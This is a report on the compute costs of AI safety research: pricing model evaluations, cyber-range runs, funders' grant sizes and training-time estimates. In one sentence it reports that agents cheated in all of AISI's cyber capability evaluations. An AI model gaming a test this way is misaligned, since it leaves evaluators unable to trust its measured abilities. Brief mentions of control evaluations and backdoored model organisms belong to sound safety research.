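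## Reported costs of evaluation projects

Evaluators usually spend most of their compute money on tokens from companies' models. They mainly need GPUs when a model's weights are public, when they train the model they plan to test, or when the test itself involves training, as some tests of agents do. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

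### Pricing an evaluation

The basic formula is:

cost = tasks × attempts × models × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + machines

Attempts are the number of times each model tries each task. Grading covers the people or models that mark the answers, and machines are the computers an agent works on. Because prices and token use differ between models, evaluators usually calculate the cost of each model separately and add up the results.

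*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and $0.10 and $0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At these prices, asking a model 500 short questions five times each, with 300 tokens per question and 500 per answer, would cost $105 with Opus and 58 cents with Gemini. Grading all 5,000 answers from both models, with 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens per answer, would add 60 cents with Gemini or about $94 with Opus. If Opus also wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the cost of its answers would rise from $105 to $1,043.

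In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its cyber ranges (simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models with public weights.

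A nonprofit that tested Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 on three such networks, with ten attempts per model on each, would spend 30 × $85 = $2,550 on tokens for Opus and 30 × $46 = $1,380 for GLM. If renting a network costs a hypothetical $1 an hour and each run lasts ten hours, the 60 runs would add $600, for a total of $4,530. With DeepSeek, renting the machines would cost eight times as much as the tokens. A program can check whether the agent reached its goal, so grading is almost free unless someone also looks for cheating, which AISI reported finding in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

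List prices can lead people to budget far too much for agents. At the Opus 4.1 input price, 100 million tokens would cost $1,500, nearly 18 times what AISI paid for Opus 4.6. Part of the gap is presumably because Opus 4.6 is a cheaper model. Caching probably explains another part, because an agent resends its whole history at every step and companies usually charge much less for text they have just processed.

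### What published benchmarks cost

The broadest collection of evaluation costs is *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face community article that promotes the EvalEval Coalition's project for sharing evaluation results. It converts GPU time to dollars at $2.50 per H100-hour and $1.50 per A10-hour. The medians below come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026).

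| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Range or estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | A language model answers questions in 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 | not given |
| TAU-bench Airline | An agent handles 50 customer service tasks | $0.31–$180 | $22 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | An agent fixes 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 | $163 |
| GAIA | An agent answers 165 questions using tools | $7.80–$2,829 | $140 |
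| RE-Bench | An agent does seven AI research tasks | $140–$840, GPUs only | not given |
| MLE-bench | An agent enters 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 | not given |
| PaperBench | An agent replicates 20 AI papers | about $9,500 | not given |

Median costs are more useful for planning than the costs of the most expensive runs. Ndzomga's medians for seven agent benchmarks, including the three in the table, add up to $790. An academic group could afford to evaluate one agent at that cost, but perhaps not twenty.

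Most of the agent figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues built to compare agents under the same conditions. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with one or two scaffolds for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and repeated tries. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Ndzomga, one of HAL's authors, reached a total of $46,000 by adding up HAL's records, including later runs. Hugging Face describes this total as an independent reproduction, but the two totals are similar because they largely cover the same spending.

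The choice of scaffold can affect an evaluation's cost more than its result. Kapoor and colleagues found that on a web navigation benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. They also found that setting models to reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, so choosing the most expensive settings would often have produced a worse score.

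When agents train models, evaluations incur GPU costs as well as token charges. In MLE-bench, each competition gives the agent an A10 for 24 hours, so one pass through the benchmark takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700, and the tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview cost about another $2,700. The RE-Bench range excludes tokens. Its low end is based on one H100 for each of the seven tasks and its high end on six, so the real hardware cost is somewhere in between.

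Grading can be expensive too. In PaperBench, an agent's attempt at one paper costs about $400 in tokens, and grading it with OpenAI's o3-mini costs $66. Grading with the larger o1 would cost about $830, about twice as much as the attempt. OpenAI made a cheaper version because many groups could not afford the full benchmark. It costs about $4,200 in total and grades the code without running it, so it does not test whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

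### Smaller tests that keep the ranking

Evaluators can use much less compute if they only want to rank models. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) examines HELM, a broad benchmark that ranks models on about 65,000 examples in 16 core scenarios, such as summarising news or answering questions. The paper uses 37 models' existing scores to simulate the effect of using fewer examples or different scenarios.

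Perlitz and colleagues then designed a procedure that uses less compute. It tests a new model on 20 examples per scenario and estimates its rank. If the model is clearly near the bottom, testing stops. Otherwise it continues with 50 examples, then 200, then 1,000, then all of them, and stops once the rank is precise enough for that part of the ranking. On seven models they had not used in the analysis, the procedure gave nearly the same ranking as full HELM. It often used 100 times less compute, and up to 200 times less.

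The savings are largest for weak models, whose exact rank matters least. Models with neighbouring ranks often swapped places even when every example was included, and Perlitz and colleagues considered HELM too unreliable to identify a single best model. Dropping whole scenarios was much riskier than dropping examples within them, because a different choice of scenarios could easily change the ranking.

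Safety evaluators often need to detect rare failures, which a ranking of models can't show. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of prompts, a test of 20 prompts has an 82% chance of missing the problem. Someone must also pay to run the full benchmark before anyone can find out which parts are unnecessary. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, suggested using its broad results to identify minimal tests that tell models apart.

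Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they have fewer tasks and each attempt is long. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of tasks and made testing roughly two to three times cheaper. Rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks, but predictions of agents' scores became much less accurate when the agents differed from earlier ones. The method also discards tasks that almost no agent can do, which may be the most important ones in a test for dangerous abilities because the evaluator is looking for the first success on such a task.

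Another approach keeps every task but stops repeating those whose results are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that its free tool for this saved between 57% and 97% of planned trials without affecting the scores. *Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, describes the test as 200 questions, each repeated ten times. An evaluator with the budget for only three attempts per task would save less, because there would be fewer repetitions to cut. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because stopping early could hide a rare but important success.

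### Costs that evaluators report themselves

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. AISI did not plant a way in, as it had in its earlier networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median costs and times of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50.

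At those medians, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $6,700, excluding unfinished runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. The network probably cost much more than the tokens. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, so even one engineer at a hypothetical $10,000 a month would have cost $50,000.

An outside researcher with $168 could not repeat the test, because AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. Testing the public model would measure the effect of the safeguards as well as the model's ability.

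Smaller cyber tasks cost much less per run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular's own runs ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. AISI attributes the total expense to the number of tasks and repeats. Its full set has 96 small tasks, so five attempts at each would cost about $4,800 per model at $10 a run.

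Irregular prefers to report cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. An agent that costs $10 a run and succeeds three times in ten has a cost per success of about $33. This is a reasonable measure of what a hacker who can keep trying would pay, although Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* notes that it leaves out the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying any people involved. Cost per success is less useful for budgeting an evaluation, because an evaluator must also pay for attempts at tasks the model never solves.

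### From one run to a whole study

The price of one run is a poor guide to the price of a study. The nonprofit in the earlier example would pay $95 for one attempt with Opus 4.6, including machines. If it also repeated the whole test with a different scaffold at the same cost, and spent as much on development as on the final runs, the total would be $380. Development at least doubled the compute used in most of the interpretability and model organism projects that reported enough detail.

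| Stage | Added cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with Opus 4.6 | $95 | $95 |
| The other 59 planned attempts with both models | $4,435 | $4,530 |
| The same test with a second scaffold | $4,530 | $9,060 |
| Development and discarded runs | $9,060 | $18,120 |

Excluding staff pay, the study costs about 190 times as much as the single attempt. Some of the weaker settings can be tested at no extra cost. To find out how a model does with 10 million tokens instead of 100 million, an evaluator can usually check how far each long run had got after 10 million. Testing a lower reasoning setting or a different scaffold requires new runs.

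Discarded runs can be a large part of the total cost. Kapoor and colleagues had spent a significant amount running one of their scaffolds for TAU-bench before they found that it had leaked test data to the agent, and they had to exclude the results. They also estimate that, before they built shared software for this work, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week.

The number of repeats an evaluation needs depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Hugging Face estimates that running every HAL evaluation eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. To justify the repeats, the article cites a customer service benchmark on which an agent succeeded 60% of the time in single runs but got only 25% of tasks right in all eight runs. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2%. The agent must therefore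 have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which one run per task could not show. An evaluator who only needs the average score could use fewer repeats and more tasks.

Evaluators often run fewer repeats so that each run can be longer. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, it gave the model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and three succeeded. It gave several older models 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail all five runs about one time in six.

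### Cheaper tokens and larger budgets

Whether evaluation is getting cheaper depends on whether the task stays the same. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for 61% less than GPT-6 Astra had. AISI also compared open-weight models with closed models of similar ability released four or five months earlier, on tasks that both models in each pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a 45-fold drop. These tasks were easy for the models, and DeepSeek did much worse than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.

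Newer models also get further with the same number of tokens. AISI reports that on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, the average number completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, which would cut the cost per success by more than half if the two models' runs cost the same.

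Costs have mostly risen for evaluators who test the newest models, because they now allow far more tokens. AISI raised its usual limit on small cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with more than 10 million. Over a similar period, the price of Anthropic's leading models stayed at about $85 per 100 million tokens for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At that rate, the maximum cost of an attempt rose from about $2 to $43. With GLM-5.2, it would still have risen to $23. Only DeepSeek's price fell enough to offset the larger limit, at 60 cents for 50 million tokens.

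The cost per question has risen even where the total cost of a benchmark has not. The most expensive HELM evaluation in 2022 cost $10,926, or at most 17 cents per example. The most expensive GAIA run cost about a quarter as much in total, but $17 per question. Benchmark designers have kept agent tests affordable by using hundreds of tasks, compared with HELM's tens of thousands, so chance has a larger effect on the score.

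A low token limit saves money but can understate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length rises to about 14 hours. The effect varies by subject, and on a health benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual budget. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, considers a plain score adequate when extra spending barely changes it, but wants a measure that accounts for spending when extra spending raises the score substantially.

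Longer tasks will need larger budgets still. AISI found that the tokens needed grow roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times the tokens. It also gives rough examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These examples rise much faster than the formula, which would turn thousands of tokens for one minute into millions or tens of millions for a 40-hour week (2,400 minutes). Budgets for the same week-long task could therefore differ by a factor of a hundred, depending on whether the evaluator used the formula or the examples.

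At least one evaluation has reached the higher figure. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. At the Opus 4.6 rate, a billion tokens would cost $850, and ten attempts at that task would cost $8,500.

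## How funders size compute grants

Few external researchers could pay for the more expensive of these projects themselves. Funders usually publish the amounts they offer but seldom explain how they chose them. Some ask each applicant for an itemised budget, which reviewers then judge. Others set one figure for everyone, either a cap on requests or an allowance per person.

### What funders offer

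The largest recent call for technical safety research came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It planned to award about $40 million over five months through its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in April 2025. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could pay for anything from credits for querying a company's model to a new research organisation. Applicants could request compute alone, under "research expenses", or as part of a project grant that also covered salaries. The call set no target for how much of the $40 million would go to compute.

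Anthropic runs a research fellowship in which its staff mentor people from outside the company. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered each fellow about $15,000 a month for compute, on top of a weekly stipend of $3,850. Fellows mainly use open models and public paid interfaces, so their costs should resemble those of other external researchers. A University of Chicago listing of the programme's later terms gives the same amounts over four months, or about $60,000 of compute per fellow. According to the participant quoted earlier, MATS gave people $1,000 a week for compute in early 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's rate.

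Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The cap is fifty times the $1,000 in credits that OpenAI offers researchers.

In an October 2026 news release carried by Targeted News Service, NVIDIA announced "a compute donation valued at $250 million over five years" for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that researchers will get $50 million a year of access to machines that NVIDIA's cloud partners host in Britain. When it made the pledge, NVIDIA had not yet agreed on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms.

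The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme typically gives $30,000 to $100,000 in cash. Applicants can also request private local compute and office space in San Francisco or Berlin. The institute strongly prefers people who will work there in person and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases.

| Funder | Date | Form | Amount | Eligible work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
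| Open Philanthropy | Closed April 2025 | Cash | Typically $50,000–$5 million per grant | Technical safety research, mainly in 21 listed areas |
| MATS | Early 2026 | Compute budget | $1,000 per person per week | Participants' projects |
| Anthropic | Cohorts from May and July 2026 | Compute budget | About $15,000 per person per month | Fellows' empirical projects |
| Thinking Machines Lab | August 2026 | Credits | Up to $50,000 | Safety research on open-weight models |
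| NVIDIA | October 2026 | Machine time | $250 million in total over five years | Agent safety and security research in the UK |
| Foresight Institute | Deadline October 2026 | Cash, local machines, office space | Typically $30,000–$100,000 in cash | Science and safety projects that rely on AI |

Some of these amounts are for one person and others for a whole country, and a dollar of machine time may not be worth a dollar of cash. At $2.50 per H100-hour, the price Hugging Face used in 2026, NVIDIA's $50 million a year would buy 20 million GPU-hours, or about 2,300 H100s running continuously. If NVIDIA values an hour at $5, researchers will get half as many hours. Dina points out that NVIDIA is funding access to its own chips, sold by its own cloud partners. The pledge could cost NVIDIA much less than $250 million, depending on what it pays those partners.

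The pledge was sized top-down. Its annual value would cover about 280 people year-round at the Anthropic fellows' rate, while there are only about 600 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide, according to the estimate cited earlier. Unless British safety researchers use far more compute than they probably do now, much of the pledged compute will go to a wider group.

Most of the compute is for the wider UK safety community. NVIDIA has also promised a share to Imperial College London and to two research labs, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London (UCL). *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit. The two labs appear to be the ones in WebWire's *UKRI launches two AI research labs to stay ahead in global race*, a June 2026 announcement of £60 million in public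 funding. One aims to build open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other aims to find ways for AI to learn without vast centralised computing power. Both aims are broader than safety, and neither obviously requires a large donation of data-centre time.

### Itemised requests

Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest. If staff liked the idea, they asked for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, that information and a short video call would usually be enough for a decision. Larger requests led to further discussion.

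In principle, this method fits the grant to the project. A group planning 40 short fine-tuning runs can ask for a few hundred dollars, and a group that wants to pretrain several models can ask for a few hundred thousand. Reviewers can also challenge a plan before anyone spends money on it, for example by asking whether the group could answer the same research question with a smaller model.

Applicants have a reason to pad their budgets. A group that needs $40,000 and expects reviewers to cut a quarter of any request will ask for about $53,000. If most applicants do this, reviewers learn to cut by a quarter, and an honest group that asks for $40,000 gets $30,000. The Canadian clusters may have had this problem. Open Philanthropy's extra scrutiny of larger grants gives applicants a reason to ask for less, because smaller requests get a quicker answer.

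An honest budget can also be too low, because it tends to leave out pilots and failed runs. A careful applicant might budget as much for these as for all the planned work, but a reviewer could easily mistake that for padding. Past usage records would help show whether the amount is justified, though a new researcher won't have any.

Reviewers may not look closely at compute estimates. When a prospective applicant asked how proposals commonly fail, Open Philanthropy replied that people ignore the eligibility criteria, don't distinguish their project from earlier work, show a poor grasp of that work, or have no experience of machine learning projects. The reply didn't mention unrealistic compute budgets. This suggests that an applicant with a spare day would do better to spend it on the literature review than on timing a test run.

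The type of grant also affects how much compute people request. Open Philanthropy's research expenses grants could not pay stipends, so applicants could not request less GPU time and hire an assistant instead, as they could with a project grant. Most respondents to CSET's survey would have spent extra money on something other than compute first, so the same person might well request more compute when applying for a research expenses grant than for a project grant.

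Universities can take part of a grant as overhead, their charge for buildings and administration. Open Philanthropy limited this to 10% of direct costs, so if a university took the full 10%, a $50,000 grant would leave $45,455 for compute. The limit matters more for rented machines than for credits, because a company can issue credits directly to the researcher.

Review can also take months, and by the time a funder decides, the model an applicant planned to test may have a successor with a different price per token. Open Philanthropy expected to answer an expression of interest within two weeks, recommended sending the full proposal within six weeks of an invitation, and aimed to decide about two months after that. An applicant who took the full six weeks would wait almost four months from first contact to decision, about as long as an Anthropic fellowship. Open Philanthropy expected to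 decide faster on some research expenses grants. Foresight's review takes about three months from the deadline.

Open Philanthropy described its call as partly an experiment to learn about demand for safety funding. Its FAQ encouraged graduate students to apply if they needed more compute for a more ambitious project, so the call could have reached some people whom surveys of existing projects miss. The call also invited expressions of interest from people who weren't sure they would accept a grant. That is a good way to hear about unusual projects, but adding up the requests would overstate how much money people were ready to use.

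### Flat allowances and caps

With a flat allowance, researchers don't have to predict how much compute they will need. An Anthropic fellow whose first idea fails can start another without revising a budget, which is useful when most of a project's compute may go to exploration. Researchers also gain nothing by exaggerating their plans, since the allowance is the same whatever they propose.

The drawback is that spending costs the researcher nothing until the allowance runs out. A fellow who could answer a question with $2,000 of compute has little reason not to spend $10,000 on a larger model or a few more random seeds. The MATS participant who admitted that the team could have been much more frugal was describing this situation. Extra seeds are often worth having, as earlier examples showed, but under a flat allowance nobody has to weigh them against other uses of the money.

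The incentive reverses for projects that cost more than the limit. A fellow with $60,000 could pretrain four versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, at roughly 5,000 H100-hours each, but not ten. People who know the limit in advance may drop such projects without mentioning them to anyone, which would make it look from the programme's records as if $60,000 was enough for everyone.

Limits are not always firm. At MATS, $1,000 a week comes to about $13,000 over three months, but a few people running reinforcement learning experiments spent more than $40,000 in that time. A programme that allows such exceptions also has to judge individual requests, but only for its heaviest users. That is probably a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it favours people who are willing to ask. A newcomer who takes the published figure literally could get a third of the compute that a bolder colleague gets.

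Under a cap, unlike an allowance, applicants still have to request an amount. Thinking Machines Lab invites anyone whose safety project "could be accelerated by additional Tinker credits" to get in touch. Almost any fine-tuning project meets that description, so applicants with a $12,000 plan may be tempted to extend it to $50,000. They are also less likely than cash grantees to economize, because they can't spend leftover credits on anything else.

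Credits for a single company's service also affect what research people do. Someone with $50,000 in Tinker credits will look for questions that fine-tuning can answer, even if a few weeks of testing unmodified models would be more useful. NVIDIA's pledge has a similar effect because, according to Dina, the work will use two NVIDIA products, the OpenShell runtime and the Sentry reference design.

None of these funders explains why it chose its figure rather than one half or twice as large. Foresight comes closest to explaining why it funds compute at all. It looks for projects that use compute to automate work instead of asking for "large team budgets", so it treats compute partly as a substitute for staff.

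### Amounts by type of research

No funder in the table appears to publish separate compute amounts for interpretability, evaluation and model organisms. Anthropic's published terms give one figure for all fellows. The fellowship's fields include interpretability, model organisms, AI control (restricting and monitoring models that might be untrustworthy), security and model welfare (Almeida, 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*).

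Thinking Machines Lab also has a single cap for all projects. It groups its suggested topics under three headings: making open models safer, understanding how alignment fails, and measuring risk. Several topics would involve model organisms or evaluations, such as studying when narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave more broadly, or fine-tuning a model to find out whether a dangerous ability is absent or merely suppressed. Interpretability isn't one of the headings, although the company says its list is deliberately incomplete.

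Open Philanthropy gave the same typical range for all 21 of its research areas. Its guide to those areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), has detailed requirements for control evaluations and for backdoored models, a kind of model organism. A control evaluation, for example, needs a realistic set of tasks, a team that designs safeguards and another that tries to defeat them. These requirements affect how much compute a project uses, but the guide doesn't include compute estimates for them.

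The call came close to setting a compute requirement in one area, the design of more transparent models, where proposals were meant to aim for at least a "Pythia-level" model. Pythia is a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. By the usual formula, the largest takes about 170 times as much compute to train as the smallest, so applicants could have read "Pythia-level" in very different ways.

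Foresight gives smaller grants for human empowerment and for AI insurance and open governance than for its other areas. The governance area is part of a wider theme that includes how independent institutions can assess AI risk, so some evaluation work might fall under the lower amounts. But the difference applies to the whole cash grant, and Foresight doesn't relate it to compute costs.

A uniform allowance covers many more projects of some kinds than of others. With H100s at $2.50 an hour, $60,000 would pay for about 95 of the small model organism projects budgeted earlier, 30 of the SAE comparisons or three of the cyber evaluation studies, but only one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining*.

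Separate rates for the three fields wouldn't solve this, because compute use varies more within each field than between fields. Pretraining one model organism, for example, can take hundreds of times as much compute as making ten with LoRA. A funder that wanted to publish rates could set them by method instead, with separate rates for recording activations, LoRA fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, and could review pretraining requests individually. For evaluations, the rate could depend on the number of tokens per attempt.

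### What $50,000 buys

At $2.50 per H100-hour, $50,000 buys 20,000 GPU-hours, enough to run two H100s continuously for more than a year. Adding 10% overhead to the compute cost reduces that to about 18,200 hours. At the $1.75 an hour implied by the costs in *Alignment Pretraining*, which used the comparable GH200, $50,000 would buy about 28,600 hours before overhead.

| Use of the money | Cost of one | Number for $50,000 |
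|---|---|---|
| Small model organism project, 252 H100-hours | $630 | 79 |
| SAE comparison, 1,001 A100-hours at $2 | $2,002 | about 25 |
| Pretraining one version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 5,000 H100-hours | $12,500 | 4 |
| Testing one agent on seven benchmarks, at median cost | $790 | 63 |
| One attempt at a simulated network with Claude Opus 4.6 | $95 | 526 |
| Full cyber study with two models, two scaffolds and development | $18,120 | 2 |

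A $50,000 grant would cover only two full studies and most of a third, even though dividing it by the price of one attempt gives 526 evaluation runs. A funder that advertised "500 evaluation runs" would therefore give applicants a poor idea of how much research they could finish.

The table applies to cash. Thinking Machines' credits pay for work on Tinker at the company's prices, and a researcher can't use them to rent GPUs elsewhere or query Claude. They might suit the model organism project well but would be useless for the cyber study.

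Cash also has limits that the table doesn't show. A researcher with $50,000 may still be unable to get 32 GPUs at once, or access to a model before its release. The model organism project costs $630, far below the $50,000 at which Open Philanthropy's typical grants began. Open Philanthropy's research expenses category was open to small requests, but someone who needs $630 might reasonably decide that a proposal and a video call aren't worth the trouble. OpenAI's $1,000 of credits would be the right size, but they can't pay for H100s.

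### Whether larger budgets are good value

Some supporters of safety research worry that compute budgets are growing faster than the results. They argue that funders examine a new hire carefully but may approve a $10,000 experiment without asking how it would reduce any serious risk. The most effective health charities can save a life for about half that. Heavy users can spend the equivalent of a year's salary on compute in a month. A broader objection is that AI companies already run many such experiments, and that tests on today's models don't address the hardest problems in alignment.

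The usual reply is that the researcher costs more than the compute. If a project deserves several months of a skilled person's time, it would be odd to abandon it over another $10,000. This argument is convincing for most of the projects in this report's worked budgets. For example, the SAE comparison costs about $2,000, which is less than one week of an Anthropic fellow's stipend.

This argument is less convincing for the larger allowances. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the stipend at a little more than $65,000 over four months, so a fellow who uses the full $60,000 of compute costs nearly as much in compute as in pay. The MATS participants who spent over $40,000 on compute in three months came close to the stipend an Anthropic fellow receives over the same period, about $50,000. For anyone who pretrains several models, compute costs more than pay.

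The reply also compares totals, but a funder has to decide whether the last part of the allowance is worth paying for. If Anthropic cut the allowance from $15,000 a month to $5,000, each fellow would cost about $85,000 in stipend and compute instead of $125,000, and the money that now supports 100 fellows would support 147. The extra $40,000 of compute is therefore worth paying for only if it makes the average fellow about 47% more productive. That seems likely for someone doing reinforcement learning on large models, but unlikely for someone whose whole project needs $2,000.

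The calculation leaves out the cost of mentors and office space. If mentors are the scarcest resource, as MATS's interviews with safety organisations suggest, the programme could not take 47 more fellows however much it spent, and giving existing fellows more compute might be the best remaining use of the money. But an independent funder that has many good applicants and does not need to find mentors would do better to set a lower default.

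There is little evidence on what compute grants achieve. Anthropic reports that more than 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers, but without a comparison group on smaller budgets, it is unclear how much the compute contributed. Chen and colleagues concluded from language-processing papers that more computing resources don't ensure greater scholarly impact, but impact in that field is a poor measure of reduced risk. The growth rate of budgets is also hard to establish because the published figures come from programmes with different purposes.

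Programmes with a flat allowance could cheaply get better evidence on how large it should be. They could give half of each cohort $5,000 a month and the other half $15,000, let anyone request more with a short explanation, and ask reviewers who didn't know the budgets to rate the finished work. The requests would show which projects the lower allowance had held back, and the ratings would show whether the extra money had improved the research.

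## Estimates checked against measured cost

Applicants, reviewers and funders rely on compute estimates, but few people have checked them against the compute the work actually used. Khandelwal and colleagues made the best comparison. They chose which hardware to test based on their survey of 50 academics, then used about 2,000 GPU-hours to time models on it.

### Chip specifications against timed training

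Khandelwal and colleagues tested nine models, five of them from the open Pythia family, on one, two, four and eight GPUs of four types. They wanted to know how long it would take to repeat each model's original training on each set of GPUs.

They first estimated training time from hardware specifications, using the usual formula with utilisation set to 100%. They then timed real training code with the original training recipe and default software. On average, the Pythia models took six times as long as estimated.

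The error varied a lot between models. The specification times in this table are calculated from Khandelwal and colleagues' FLOP totals and chip speed, for four A100s. They reported the other times.

| Model | From specifications | Ordinary settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2.7 days | 18 days | 3 days |
| Pythia-410M | 7.7 days | 59 days | 12 days |
| Pythia-1B | 17.7 days | 41 days | 18 days |
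| Pythia-2.8B | 50 days | could not run | 71 days |
| Pythia-6.9B | 121 days | could not run | 170 days |

With ordinary settings, the 410-million-parameter model took longer to train than the 1-billion-parameter model, although it needs less than half as much calculation. No estimate based on FLOP alone could have predicted this. Estimates based on specifications also give training times for jobs that can't run. When Khandelwal and colleagues used more than one GPU with ordinary settings, 9 of the 20 combinations of Pythia model and GPU type were infeasible, for reasons such as running out of memory.

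The main mistake in the specification estimates was to assume that chips never wait for data from memory. The FLOP totals can also be too low because automatic counters may include only matrix multiplications. The estimates also leave out the time needed to update the model's parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues didn't measure how much each of these contributed.

Even the peak speed used in an estimate can be wrong. Khandelwal and colleagues list 760 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, while Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 989 trillion for the H800, which they say has the same peak speed as the H100. NVIDIA sells more than one version of the H100, and choosing the wrong one changes an estimate by about 30%.

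### Copying the original developers' cost

A group could instead use the compute reported by a model's developers as its estimate. Pythia-1B was originally trained on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s would need 164 GPU-days with ordinary settings and 72 after tuning, so the original figure is 2.7 times too high for a group that tunes its code. Across all the models, tuned training on eight A100s took a third of the original compute on average.

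For Pythia-1B, almost all of the difference came from tuning. The gap between 192 and 164 GPU-days could be mostly rounding, because "three days" might mean anything from two and a half to three and a half days, which is 160 to 224 GPU-days.

Some of the tuning methods make training faster. They include compiling the model into code optimised for the GPU, swapping standard layers for faster handwritten versions, and doing 32-bit multiplication at slightly lower precision. Other methods save memory but slow training down, for example by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, or by splitting the model across GPUs. The saved memory can make room for larger batches, which sometimes more than makes up for the lost time.

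It is hard to guess which memory-saving methods will help. Khandelwal and colleagues tried up to 22 combinations for each model and set of GPUs. With more than one GPU, the best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median one, and the median was 1.7 times slower than using none. A group that picked a combination at random could therefore easily make its training slower. Testing every combination takes about two hours on average, or 8 GPU-hours on four A100s. For Pythia-1B, this testing would save about 2,200 GPU-hours compared with ordinary settings.

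At $2 per GPU-hour, a budget based on the original developers' figure would be about $9,200, but the run would cost about $7,900 with ordinary settings and $3,500 after tuning. A budget based on the specifications would be $3,400, which happens to be close to the cost for a group that tunes its code. A group that budgeted $3,400 and didn't tune its code would run out of money 43% of the way through.

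### What a few timed steps can miss

The 41 and 18 days are themselves extrapolations. Khandelwal and colleagues found the largest batch that fitted in memory, did a warm-up, then timed three passes through the model and three parameter updates. From these they calculated the time for one full training step and multiplied it by the number of steps, which is 143,000 for Pythia-1B. Fully training that one model would have taken 1,728 GPU-hours even after tuning, nearly as many as they used for all their tests.

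Three timed passes won't reveal occasional problems such as crashes. Khandelwal and colleagues also used randomly generated data and assumed that real data would be prepared in advance, so their timings would not include delays from slow storage like those on the CAIS cluster. They acknowledge that real runs may have extra overhead. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* reports that validation and evaluation during training runs took 10% of the compute in the project to build the speech model Moshi. If Pythia-1B needed the same share, its training would take 20 days instead of 18.

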